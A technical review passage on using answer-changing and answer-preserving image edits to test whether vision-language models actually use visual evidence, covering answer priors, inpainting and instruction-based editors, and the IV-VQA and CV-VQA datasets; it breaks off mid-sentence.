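# Answer-changing and answer-preserving image edits for testing and training vision-language models

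## Visual questions, image evidence and the editing tools

Visual question answering is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about a picture, such as how many people are on the bench, what colour the bus is, or whether the shop is open. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the open-ended form of the task, with uses such as helping the visually impaired in mind. They released a dataset of about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and ten million answers, and pointed out that the task is easy to score automatically because many correct answers are only a few words long. Vision-language models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, which take images and text as input and produce text, now do this task. Such a model typically converts the picture into tokens (short lists of numbers) and feeds them to a language model together with the question.

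A model can answer a question about a picture correctly without using the picture. One way to test whether it used the picture is to edit it and ask the same question again. If the question is "What color is the bus?" and the bus is red, an editor can make the bus blue, which changes the correct answer, or repaint the building behind it, which does not. In both cases, the editor knows what the second answer should be. The original and edited pictures, shown with the same question, form an edited pair.

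### How a model can be right without the evidence

The questions people ask about pictures have lopsided answers. Goyal, Khot and colleagues reported in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) that in the 2015 dataset, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". This is partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the picture, so they asked about a clock tower mostly when there was one. A program that always answers "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scores 87% on them without reading the rest of the question or opening the image. Researchers call an expectation based on what the answer usually is, before looking at the evidence, a prior.

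Much newer models can still answer many visual questions correctly from the text alone. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six widely used benchmarks without the images, and didn't tell the models that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they reach with the images. The same group trained a small text-only language model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, and it beat radiologists on held-out questions by more than ten percent on average.

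The 70–80% figure needs some care because it is a ratio of accuracy without the image to accuracy with it, and lucky guesses count towards it. Random guessing gets half of all two-option questions right, so a model that scores 75% with the image would keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing. The number of options also has a large effect on scores. In *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models scored 18–26 points lower on the same 192 questions with the original two to five options than with only two. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) withheld the image, as Asadi and colleagues had done, and found a far steeper fall. Six open-weight models answered 40–69% of a mixed set of ordinary benchmark questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it. How much a model can guess evidently depends heavily on the questions.

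Withholding the picture also fails to detect guesses based on recognising the object in it. If a model is shown a photograph of a chicken and asked how many legs this animal has, it will probably answer "two", which is correct, whether it counted the legs or only recognised a chicken. Without the photograph, the model can't tell what the animal is, so it fails, and a tester might conclude that it had been counting. Editing the photograph to add a third leg can distinguish the two cases, because a model that counts should answer "three", while one that relies on recognition should still answer "two".

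*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) did this with birds and made similar changes to four-legged animals, brand logos, flags and game boards. The five models tested, the best available in spring 2025, made no mistakes on a check set of unmodified pictures. On the altered pictures, they counted correctly 17% of the time, and about three quarters of all answers were the familiar number or fact that the researchers had predicted.

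Models have improved since then, but the gap remains. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, built 554 pairs of pictures, one showing the normal number of some part and the other an abnormal number, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Of the models' errors on altered pictures, 77% were exactly the normal count, which is hard to explain as miscounting. The main test was run with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and switching it on for four of the models raised accuracy by only 3.8 points. Replacing the animal's name in the question, for example writing "animal" for "parrot", also made almost no difference. So the models got the expectation from the picture itself, by recognising the subject and giving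 its usual number.

Both sets of pictures contradict something that is nearly always true. The falls in accuracy therefore show what happens when a picture contradicts expectation, which is rare in everyday photographs, and are not an error rate for ordinary use. They do establish that a model can score perfectly on ordinary pictures while hardly counting at all.

### Why builders edit pictures instead of finding pairs

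The first large attempt to make models rely on the image used natural photographs. For each picture and question in the 2015 dataset, Goyal and colleagues had a program find the 24 most similar pictures in the collection. A paid worker then chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other workers answered the question for the chosen picture. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image–question pairs. A model that receives only the question cannot answer correctly for both the original picture and the chosen one. The best system they tested, winner of that year's public challenge, fell from 60.4% on the old test questions to 54.2% on the balanced ones.

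One weakness of natural pairs is that sometimes no partner image exists. Workers gave up on 22% of the questions, often because the answer hardly varies. When the question was what colour the banana is, for example, they could not find a photograph of a banana that wasn't yellow. Priors are strongest on these questions, so the method loses the most informative cases.

The other weakness is that two photographs differ in many ways at once. Suppose the question is whether the traffic light is red, and the pair consists of two street scenes, one with a red light and one with a green. A model that gets both right may have used the light, or it may have used the cars, which are stopped in one picture and halfway across the junction in the other. We can't tell which from its answers. If someone instead recolours the light in the first photograph, the cars are stopped in both versions, and a model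 that relies on the cars will give the same answer twice. Ideally, an edited pair differs in only one respect, so a change in the model's answer has only one possible cause in the image.

Goyal and colleagues knew that earlier researchers had taken this approach with clip art, asking people to rearrange scenes until the answer changed, but they wrote that such precise editing was not possible in real images. Three years later, in *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) automated a limited version of it by erasing objects from photographs. They expected the answer to stay the same when they removed an object the question did not concern, and to drop by one when they removed one of the objects being counted.

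Auditors, safety researchers and others who oversee AI systems also want such pairs, because they need to know what an answer rested on and cannot simply rely on the model's own account. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested confidently described images nobody had supplied, and these descriptions read just like descriptions of real images. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, treat the model's explanation as a hypothesis to test. If the model calls a man a firefighter because of the hose in his hands, they replace the hose and ask again. When an edit changes the correct answer, the edited region must be what made the difference, so the pair shows which evidence matters in a way an ordinary photograph does not. Such pairs can therefore serve as an answer key for evidence monitors, which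 are tools that report which parts of the input a model's answer depended on. The key covers only what determines the correct answer, but a particular model's answers to the two images provide evidence of whether it used that region.

### Filling a hole and following an instruction

Builders make their image pairs with two kinds of tool. One is an inpainter, which takes an image and a mask marking the area to replace, and fills that area to match the surroundings. Engineers usually train an inpainter by hiding random patches of ordinary photographs and having the network reproduce what was there, so any photograph can serve as training data. *RORem* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this also teaches the network to restore hidden objects. A person who masks a bird usually wants empty sky, but may get another bird.

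Most current inpainters are diffusion models. During training, the network learns to predict random noise added to an image. To generate an image, it starts from noise and removes it step by step. For inpainting, the network also receives the mask and the visible part of the image, which lets it match the fill to its surroundings.

The inpainter's great advantage for testing comes from a step after generation. Let x be the original image, g the generator's output, and m the mask, with the value 1 inside the hole and 0 outside. The builder computes

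y = m · g + (1 − m) · x

for every pixel. Wherever m is 0, y equals x exactly. Wasserman, Rotstein and colleagues (2024), in *Paint by Inpaint*, used a blend of this kind across roughly a million image pairs to confine differences to the masked area. The guarantee is arithmetical and does not depend on how good the generator is, provided the builder saves the file without lossy compression. If the mask has a soft edge, the strip along it is a mixture of old and new.

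Without that step there is no such guarantee, even for an inpainter. Many generators work on a compressed version of the image made by an autoencoder (a network that squeezes the picture into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it), which loses some detail. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss from compressing and reconstructing a picture without editing it. The fidelity reported for its own autoencoder works out to a typical error of about 7 steps on the 256-step scale of pixel brightness, compared with about 14 for an older Stable Diffusion autoencoder. A person would seldom notice these errors, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison would find differences all over the image.

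An instruction-based editor takes an image and a sentence, such as "make the bus blue", and usually no mask. FLUX.1 Kontext, from Black Forest Labs, is a well-documented example. The company describes the task as learning the distribution p(x | y, c), the probability of a new image x given the original image y and the instruction c. The model's autoencoder turns y into tokens. The program appends these to the noisy tokens that will become x, with a position label to distinguish the two sets. Using the tokens of y and the words of c, the network turns the noisy tokens step by step into those of a finished picture. The decoder then converts the tokens of x into pixels.

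The network redraws the whole image without copying any pixels from the old one. If the background looks the same afterwards, it is because the network learned to reproduce it by training on millions of examples in which the background should stay the same.

Supplying a mask to an editor of this kind may not help much. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, a reply to the user's complaint quotes the company's documentation for gpt-image-1, which describes the mask as guidance whose shape the model may not follow precisely. The remedy is again to paste the approved edit back into the original, as OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises for users who need part of an image to remain identical. The redrawn picture must then line up with the old one, and the user must again decide where the edit ends.

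The tools therefore suit different edits. An inpainter works well for erasing an object because the object's outline provides the mask. Changing what a person is holding, or adding a third leg to a chicken, is easier to describe in a sentence than to outline, because the new content has no outline in the image yet.

### From GANs to the editors of 2026

In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues used an inpainter that was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones, forcing the first to improve. It could fill small holes, but filling larger ones left the image heavily distorted, so the researchers removed an object only if its largest instance took up less than 10% of the image. Later diffusion models, such as RePaint and the Stable Diffusion inpainters, fill holes using what a large image generator has learned about how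 scenes look.

Training an editor to follow written instructions requires pictures from before and after an edit, along with the instruction. Natural photographs of this kind are scarce because, as Wasserman and colleagues note, the two pictures must be identical outside the edited region. InstructPix2Pix, whose approach later systems followed, used synthetic data instead. A language model wrote the instructions and an image generator produced both pictures. The two pictures often differed outside the intended region, and the quality of the data limited the editor trained on it. Wasserman and colleagues used an inpainter to erase objects from real photographs, then trained an editor on the pairs in reverse, so that it learned to add objects with a real photograph as its target.

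By the middle of 2025, editing had become a standard function of general image models. FLUX.1 Kontext, released in June, could generate or edit an image in three to five seconds. OpenAI and Google built editing into their chat systems, and the Chinese Qwen team released Qwen-Image-Edit. Google's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, is better known as Nano Banana. According to Ding and colleagues, this generation of models keeps changes more local than the GAN tools did. The models can also produce the partner images missing from VQA v2, such as a banana that is not yellow, from a one-sentence request. Alzahrani and colleagues made all their pairs with Nano Banana, checked each by hand and regenerated those that failed.

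Google announced Nano Banana 2, also called Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, early in 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, which runs on GPT-Image-2, on 21 April. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model can "preserve requested details". In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promised a model better at editing only what the user asked for.

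These descriptions come from the seller and claim only improvement, but people building image pairs need more than that. OpenAI's guide to the even newer GPT-Image-2.6 is more cautious. In one of its examples, both versions of the model turn a striped vase solid blue and leave the dried stems in it unchanged, but OpenAI still tells the reader to compare the rest of each image with the original.

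## When an edit changes the correct answer and when it preserves it

The correct answer to question q about image I, written A(I, q), is the answer a careful person would give after looking at the image. An edit that turns I into a new image I′ is answer-changing for q if A(I′, q) differs from A(I, q), and answer-preserving if they are the same.

Suppose a photograph shows a market stall with three crates of apples and one of lemons, and a woman in a green coat behind them. An editor replaces the lemons with apples. The edit is answer-changing for the question "How many crates of apples are there?" because the correct answer goes from three to four. It is answer-preserving for "What colour is the woman's coat?" because the correct answer is still green. It is also answer-preserving for "How many crates are there?", even though that question is about the part of the image the editor changed.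 *Question-Conditioned Counterfactual Image Generation for VQA* (Pan, Goyal and Lee, 2019) gives the example of recolouring a skateboard wheel, which matters to a question about the wheel's colour but not to one about the board's deck.

Whether an edit changes the answer also depends on the rest of the image. The answer to "Are there any lemons?" goes from yes to no on this stall, but it would stay yes if a second crate of lemons stood on the ground nearby. A builder also can't mark part of a picture as relevant once and reuse the mark for every question. The lemon crate is the answer-relevant region when the question is about apples, but when the question is about the coat, it is a distractor region, a part of the image with no bearing on the correct answer.

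All this assumes that the answer A has a single value, but people often disagree about photographs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore edited only pictures for which all ten people asked had given the same answer to the question.

### Changing the correct answer or only the model's

M(I, q) is the answer a particular model gives to question q about image I. In some early work on visual question answering, researchers edited images to change M, whether or not the correct answer, A, also changed.

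Pan and colleagues wanted to explain why a model gives a particular answer. They reasoned that if a model calls a bus yellow, a user could learn why by seeing a nearly identical picture for which the model's answer changes. They trained an image generator with three penalties, which discouraged it from leaving the model's answer unchanged, straying from the original pixels, and producing unrealistic images. The training did not check what the correct answer for the new picture was.

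The method worked for colours. On questions beginning "what color", the model's accuracy, scored against the old answers, fell from 72.64% to 34.02% on the edited pictures, and in the examples shown a person named the same new colour as the model. Over all questions, accuracy fell only from 64.33% to 57.64%. Outside colour, the edits often failed to change the model's answer, or changed it without changing anything a person could see. After one edit, the model answered "yes" when asked whether a skateboard was made of plastic, but a person still answered "no", so M had changed while A had not. This is a false flip, a change in the model's answer after an answer-preserving edit.

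*COIN* (Boukhers, Hartmann and Jürjens, 2022) tried to confine edits to the object the question was about. It computed a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the model's answer and let the generator make large changes only there. The edits changed the model's answer for 37.8% of 12,096 images, and did so more often for colour questions (38.1%) than for shape questions (25.5%). In one shape example, the model's answer changed from "triangle" to "square" although the outline of the road sign had hardly changed.

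The team also asked 94 people to judge a sample. They rated the model's answer to the edited picture correct in only 40.5% of cases, so its new answers can't be used as the correct ones. The edits did not cause all the errors, since people rated the model correct on only 45.8% of the original pictures.

Edits like these can still help a user see where a model went wrong. When the model called some black flags red and white, for example, the heatmap and the edit both fell on a different part of the picture. But someone still has to look at I′ and work out the correct answer, A(I′, q). Until then, a tester can't tell whether the model updated its answer correctly or was fooled. Builders of test pairs therefore choose the new correct answer first and then edit the picture to make it true.

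### Cases that strain the definitions

Erasing one of three dogs changes the answer to "How many dogs are there?" from three to two, but erasing the only dog leaves "What colour is the dog?" without an answer. One solution is to allow "cannot tell" as a value of A, which makes the second edit answer-changing. *Certainly Uncertain* (2024) erased every instance of the object a question asked about and replaced the correct answer with phrases such as "I don't know". *VB* (2026), a test of what is visible in photographs, also counts abstaining as correct when a careful person could not decide, but it excludes those items from its headline scores.

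A model may name a colour for the missing dog simply because it hardly ever abstains. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models an explicit "unknown" option. When given no image, six never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. A model may also abstain for the wrong reason. *UNK-VQA* (2023) made questions unanswerable by, among other things, blacking out the relevant object or covering it with a patch from elsewhere in the picture. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) objects that such edits can introduce shortcuts. For instance, a model could learn to abstain whenever it finds a black shape.

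A question can also be unanswerable for reasons other than missing evidence. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) reports the reasons recorded for 5,000 unanswerable UNK-VQA items, some of which had the question altered instead of the image. Missing information accounted for 22.6% and several plausible answers for 19.2%. The remaining items were hard to understand or depended on outside knowledge. For most questions, then, adding new evidence to the image is cleaner than removing the old evidence. Questions about number or presence are an exception, because an object's absence answers them.

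Redundant evidence causes a different problem. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer version of their test of model explanations, describes a model that identifies a car by its headlights, tires and windshield. Erasing the headlights removes real evidence but preserves the answer, because the object is still plainly a car. The paper calls a feature necessary if altering it alone leaves the old answer unsupported, and calls the remaining features sufficient if they still support that answer. A model that says "car" both before and after the edit has made no mistake unless it still cites the headlights. Editing one feature at a time can therefore miss evidence that matters, since erasing the headlights, the tires or the windshield alone might preserve the answer, while erasing all three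 changes it.

An object can also matter to the answer when neither the question nor the answer mentions it. Agarwal and colleagues treated such objects as safe to erase. When they erased the ball from a photograph of a soccer match, all three models they tested changed their answer to "tennis". The researchers counted this as an error because the field and the players still showed which sport it was, which seems fair for that photograph. But in a close-up of a boot, some grass and a ball, the ball may be all that distinguishes soccer from rugby, so erasing it would remove the answer. A rule based on the words of the question would treat both photographs the same way, so someone has to check whether the edited image still shows the answer.

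In other pictures, the surroundings make an answer likely without settling it. Lan and colleagues took yes/no questions about whether an object, such as a baseball glove, was in the picture, kept only cases where it was, and painted exactly the object's pixels black. On the main set of questions, their seven models still answered "yes" 67–94% of the time, compared with 93–99% before. "No" is hardly the correct answer after this edit, because the patch hides the object without showing that it has gone. A person who saw a baseball player with a glove-shaped black patch on one hand would also think there was probably a glove. Blacking out the whole rectangle around the object, which also hides its outline, lowered the figure to 44–84%.

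Replacing the object with something unrelated avoids this difficulty. When Lan and colleagues used an image model to do this, six vision-language models still answered "yes" 27–63% of the time. Those answers are clearly wrong unless another glove is visible in the image.

The definitions can handle such cases if A records only what the image establishes, not what it makes likely. Blacking out the glove then changes the answer to "cannot tell", and swapping it changes the answer to "no". Erasing the other players from the field does not change the answer, because the glove is still visible, even though a model might assign the glove a lower probability without them.

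### A small change with a certain effect

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 687 edited pairs, has two requirements for an answer-changing edit. The pixel change must be as small as possible, to isolate the cause of any change in the model's answer. The edit must also change the image's meaning enough to make the new correct answer certain, so that a model repeating its old answer is definitely wrong. In a puzzle about weights on a balance, for example, the edit might change only one label, from 8 kg to 4 kg.

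The correct answer is easiest to establish with certainty when a program draws the picture. For 515 of the pairs, the program holds the scene as a list of objects, positions and values. A solver computes the correct answer from the list, the program changes one entry, and the solver computes the answer again, so A is literally a function that a computer evaluates. *VICO* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2026) similarly makes training pictures from computer-drawn scenes and from charts whose data tables are available. It has no such solver for photographs, so it makes only answer-preserving edits to them. These edits change the background or objects that don't affect the answer, and *VICO* rejects any edit that overlaps a protected area around the objects the question depends on.

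The two requirements conflict. The smallest edit that changes the correct answer may also be the easiest to miss, and a model that fails to detect a digit on a label makes a different error from one that detects it but doesn't use it in its answer.

### What an unchanged answer shows

Testers who use answer-changing edits rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The edit changed the correct answer.
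2. It changed nothing else that matters.
3. The model can do the task and can see the change.
4. The model's answers are otherwise stable.

If all four conditions hold and the model gives the same answer to both images, it failed to use the evidence that determines the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues make this claim strongly, writing that an unchanged prediction "directly diagnoses failure to use that premise", meaning the visual fact that the edit altered. However, each condition can fail, and some failures weaken the conclusion more than others.

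An edit may leave the old answer defensible. If an editor turns a blue sweater turquoise, a model that answers "blue" for both images is arguably correct both times. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) guards against this in multiple-choice questions. The model that plans the edit must choose an option that will become unambiguously true while the old answer becomes unambiguously false, and must reject any option that would leave two plausible answers. The editor may still carry out the plan badly.

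Checking the finished picture is better. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed one essential part, such as a kettle's spout, from the object in each of 452 photographs and asked whether the part was visible. Three people answered the same question without knowing which pictures were edited, and 97.6% of their answers on the edited pictures were "not visible". The team had sent pictures back for re-editing when at least two of the three still saw the part, so this figure is weak evidence of how often editors succeed. It does establish the correct answers for the released pictures.

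Guaranteeing that nothing else changed is harder, because the original usually comes from a camera and the edited version from a generator. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the original is 450 pixels square and the edit is 1,024. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Gemini to redraw the originals too, with the answer unchanged, so that both images came from the same model. This removes differences caused by traits common to all the generator's images, but it doesn't prevent unintended changes, such as moving a bird's wing while adding a leg.

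Still, stray changes are less of a threat here than they may seem, because a model that repeats its answer has done so despite extra reasons to change it, such as a new leg, texture or resolution. Leftover details that support the old answer are more dangerous. For example, if an editor paints a red bus blue but leaves its red reflection in a shop window, the picture contains evidence for both colours.

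The weakest premise is probably that the model can do the task and see the change. Testers usually support it with the model's accuracy on the originals. The nine models that Luo and colleagues tested, all released in 2026, answered 94–99.8% of the originals correctly but only 40–70% of the edited pictures. However, every original contains the part in question, so a program that always answered "visible" would score 100% on them. The nine models evidently don't do this, since they noticed many of the missing parts, but recognising a spout that is there doesn't prove that a model can notice when one is missing. When Zhu and colleagues altered more of the details that settled the answer, models repeated their original answers less often, so some of the repeats probably came from changes too small to notice.

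One way to tell whether a model failed to see an edit or saw it but didn't use it is to examine the model's internal state. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used 197 of Vo and colleagues' image pairs, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, counted correctly on 138 of the normal pictures and gave the same answer for the edited versions of 131 of them. The researchers then trained probes, small networks that predict the count from the model's internal state at each layer. In 49.8% of the cases where this model gave the familiar number, a reliable probe at some middle layer assigned more than 50% probability to the true count. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 62.5%.

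In those cases, the model seems to have encoded the information but later defaulted to the familiar number. Consistent with this, copying a late-layer state from the edited picture's run into the normal picture's run pushed the output towards the edited count, while copying an early-layer state had almost no effect. In the remaining cases, the model may never have encoded the extra leg. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Luo and colleagues trained one that distinguished their edited pictures from the originals better than the model's own answers did, but they caution that it may have detected traces of the editing instead of the missing part.

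A model's answers alone can't show which kind of failure occurred. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that a repeated answer may come from an expectation, memorised material or an error of perception. The distinction may not matter to a tester who only wants to know whether to trust the model's answers, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to repair the model.

Models can change their answers after trivial changes to the image or question. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), models including GPT-4o often changed an answer after a shift of a few pixels or a harmless rewording. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on a range of edits that preserved a picture's meaning, such as rotating it or laying text over it. For 37.6% of images, at least one of these edits changed the model's answer, so the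 figure overstates the effect of a typical edit.

Instability of this kind mostly hides failures to use evidence, because it makes answers change when they otherwise wouldn't. It can also cause a false alarm when a model that would usually notice the edit misses it once. Luo and colleagues asked each model the same questions twice. On whether the part was missing, models gave the same answer both times on 77–95% of items, depending on the model, but no model's overall rate changed by more than four points. The argument is therefore much safer for a rate over hundreds of pairs than for a single pair.

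Even with all four premises in place, the conclusion needs one qualification. An answer is only the most probable of several candidates, and the evidence can shift the probabilities without changing which comes first. Lan and colleagues measured this with

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no).

If "yes" and "no" are the only two options and Δ falls from 4 to 1, the probability of "yes" drops from 98% to 73%, and the model still answers "yes". In the experiments, Δ fell after every edit to the object in question, but often stayed above zero. So when the answer doesn't change, the evidence may still have had an effect, just not one large enough to change the outcome.

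### Why a changed answer proves less

A changed answer may still be wrong, such as "four" for a bird with three legs. The answer may also change because the model is unstable. Zhu and colleagues made edits of matching size in parts of the image irrelevant to the question, and GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 40% of them, compared with 2% for Qwen3.6-Plus. So when GPT-5-mini changes its answer after a relevant edit, it may not be because the edit was relevant. Boukhers and colleagues found that their heatmaps sometimes shifted after an edit, and pointed out that the model might be giving a new answer because it was now focusing on another region, not because of the edit itself.

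A model can give the correct new answer without using the right evidence. If every edited animal in a test has exactly one extra leg, a model that recognises the texture the editor leaves could add one to the usual number without counting.

Removing a distraction can have a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues found that erasing a pink umbrella from a picture changed models' answers about a balloon's colour from wrong to right, although the balloon had not changed. With the simplest of their three models, 6.9% of answer-preserving edits turned a wrong answer into a right one. They estimated that random disturbance would do this about 0.013% of the time, but this assumes a model spreads its guesses evenly over 3,000 possible answers. No model does, so the true gap is smaller. Still, the models' answers depended on the umbrella, which can't have been evidence about the balloon. Anyone testing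 them only on the edited picture would have wrongly concluded that their answers were based on the balloon alone.

Ding and colleagues therefore treat their test as able to expose a fault but not to prove there is none. A pass means only that the edits they tried revealed no inconsistency. Testers can make the test harder to pass by applying both answer-changing and answer-preserving edits to the same image and question. The model must then switch to the new correct answer when an edit changes the answer-relevant region, and keep its original answer when an edit changes something else. A model that changes its answer at random will fail on the answer-preserving edits, and one that always gives the familiar answer will fail on the answer-changing ones.

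## Removing objects by inpainting

Inpainters are well suited to removing objects. Agarwal and colleagues used removal to build two datasets, IV-VQA (IV for invariant), where the edits preserve the answer, and CV-VQA (CV for covariant), where they change it. Together, these were the first large collection with both kinds of edit.

The pictures and questions came from VQA v2, which uses photographs from COCO, a Microsoft dataset in which people have outlined objects in 80 categories, such as person, car and dining table. The model that removed the objects came from *Adversarial Scene Editing* (Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, 2018). It is a GAN in which one network marks the object and another fills the hole. Shetty and colleagues trained it without before-and-after pairs, using only a list of the objects in each image.

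### Removing what the question does not mention

The procedure for IV-VQA has five steps:

1. Keep a question only if all ten people who answered it gave the same answer.
2. Match the objects named in the question and answer to COCO categories, so that a question about a taxi counts as a question about a car.
3. List the categories present in the picture and cross out the ones matched in step 2. Anything left is a candidate for removal.
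4. Reject a candidate if its largest instance covers more than 10% of the image, or if it overlaps the objects in the question or answer by 10% or more.
5. Erase the candidate and keep the old answer as the correct one.

The size limit keeps the holes small enough for the GAN. The overlap limit stops the eraser from taking a bite out of the thing the question is about. If R is the candidate and Q is whatever the question or answer names, then

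overlap = area(M_R ∩ M_Q) / area(M_Q),

where M_R and M_Q are the masks of the two, slightly enlarged. Suppose the question is whether the man is smiling, his mask covers 40,000 pixels, and a suitcase's mask shares 6,000 of them. The overlap is 15%, so the suitcase stays. A coffee cup that shares 1,000 pixels with him has an overlap of 2.5%, so it can go.

The formula treats all parts of the man alike, which is a weakness. If he is holding the cup just below his chin, those 1,000 pixels may include his mouth, and the answer to the question would then depend on pixels the inpainter generated.

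### Removing one of the things being counted

For CV-VQA, the team took counting questions and erased one instance of the counted object, so that the correct answer changes from n to n − 1. They allowed no overlap at all here, because a partly erased zebra, for example, would make the new count debatable.

Suppose a photograph shows three zebras, two of them so close together that their masks touch. Only the third, which stands alone, is eligible for removal. After the program erases it, the correct answer to "How many zebras are there?" changes from three to two.

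The scoring compares the model's two answers and counts the pair as a "flip" if the second is not exactly one less than the first. The name is confusing because a model that repeats its answer also counts as flipping.

| Answer with three zebras | Answer with two zebras | Result under CV-VQA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Consistent, both answers right |
| 3 | 3 | Flip, right to wrong |
| 2 | 2 | Flip, wrong to right |
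| 5 | 5 | Flip, wrong to wrong |
| 4 | 3 | Consistent, although both answers are wrong |

The last row shows that a model can pass without counting correctly in either picture. In the third row, a model that answers "2" to every counting question gets credit for moving from wrong to right, although its answer never changed.

IV-VQA has roughly 376,000 edited image–question pairs, and CV-VQA has about 13,000. Counting questions are only a small part of VQA v2, and the ban on overlap rules out most crowded scenes.

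### How the models of 2019 did

All three models that Agarwal and colleagues tested predate today's vision-language models, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The simplest, CNN+LSTM, combined one summary of the whole picture with one of the question. SAAA added attention, which lets a model give some parts of the picture more weight than others. SNMN broke each question into small operations, such as finding an object. After answer-preserving removals, CNN+LSTM changed its answers 17.9% of the time, SAAA 7.9% and SNMN 6.5%.

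The team sorted these false flips into three types. For CNN+LSTM, 7.4% of edits turned a right answer into a wrong one, 6.9% turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 3.5% turned one wrong answer into another. Because the first two types nearly cancel out, the model's accuracy fell by only about half a point even though more than a sixth of its answers changed. A tester who compared only overall accuracy before and after the edits would have noticed almost none of these changes.

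Wrong-to-right flips are the most informative. In a right-to-wrong flip, the eraser may have smudged something the model needed. Smudging is unlikely to correct a mistake, so in a wrong-to-right flip the removed object was probably misleading the model, as the umbrella was in the balloon picture.

The main alternative explanation is that the model was almost undecided and any disturbance would have changed its answer. This is a serious possibility for yes/no questions, where any change from a wrong answer gives the right one. Wrong-to-right flips are therefore stronger evidence on open questions, such as those about colour, where a random change would usually give another wrong answer.

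All three models flipped on more than 78% of CV-VQA pairs, but this result doesn't distinguish a model that uses the picture but miscounts from one that ignores it. A model that ignored the picture would give the same number twice and flip on 100% of pairs. Poor counting is enough to produce a rate as high as the models' own. *MUTANT* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) lists a standard model of the period as scoring 42% on VQA v2's number questions. If a model were right 42% of the time on each picture, independently, it would get both right on only 18% of pairs. The independence assumption is crude, since two nearly identical pictures should get related answers, and a pair of wrong answers can pass by luck. The IV-VQA result is easier to interpret because the model only had to give the same answer twice.

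### What fine-tuning on the edits achieved

Agarwal and colleagues also trained the models on a mixture of original and edited pictures. For counting, they compared models fine-tuned only on counting questions with models fine-tuned on the same questions plus the edits. Adding the CV-VQA edits reduced flips on answer-changing pairs by about 40% and accuracy by 1–4%, both in relative terms. The flip rate started in the high seventies (percent), so the models still failed on nearly half the pairs. The team also reports that the training corrected some errors on unedited photographs, which matters more than a better score on edits made by the same object-removal model.

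Later work on IV-VQA found a similar trade-off. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) trained SAAA with an extra penalty, weighted by a parameter λ, for inconsistency between the original and edited pictures. A large λ raised consistency to 98% but lowered accuracy by 6–7%, while a moderate λ made the model more consistent without reducing its accuracy. A competing method in the same comparison reduced flips from 8.6% to 7.1% and raised accuracy from 64.2% to 64.6%.

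A large λ hurts performance because a model can become perfectly consistent on IV-VQA by ignoring the image. Only answer-changing edits, such as those in CV-VQA, penalize this.

### An object nobody mentions can still matter

IV-VQA relies on the assumption that an object is irrelevant if neither the question nor the answer names it. This assumption can fail, as with the soccer ball discussed earlier, and it is weakest for questions that name no object, such as "Is it safe to cross?" or "What room is this?" Any object in the picture could then be removed, even one that determines the answer, such as an oncoming car or an oven.

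The rule as stated can also fail when a question is about something outside COCO's 80 categories. Stickers are not a COCO category, so if the question is what colour the sticker is, the rule protects nothing and would let the program erase the laptop that the sticker is on.

Agarwal and colleagues had three people check a sample of the edits, and removing a stray object from a street scene surely leaves the right answer unchanged in most cases. But some of the flips counted as false must be correct, because the edit did change the right answer. This probably matters little when one model flips almost three times as often as another on the same edits, but more when someone treats 6.5% as a model's error rate.

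This kind of error does more damage in training. Gokhale and colleagues used the same rule to make 159,899 training examples by removing objects, treating an object as critical if the question mentions it, a synonym or a broader term. They extended the counting edit to several objects at once, so removing m of them changes the answer from n to n − m. For yes/no questions, their rule changes "yes" to "no" only when every instance of the object is removed. When the program removed an unmentioned object, it kept the old answer. If that object was evidence for the answer, the example trains the model to give an answer that the picture no longer supports.

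One way to find unmentioned evidence is to ask people why they gave their answer. Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, used two datasets in which each answer comes with a written human explanation. They matched words to COCO categories much as Agarwal and colleagues had, mapping "van" and "SUV" to car and "desk" to dining table, and erased objects with a diffusion inpainter. Their candidates for removal were

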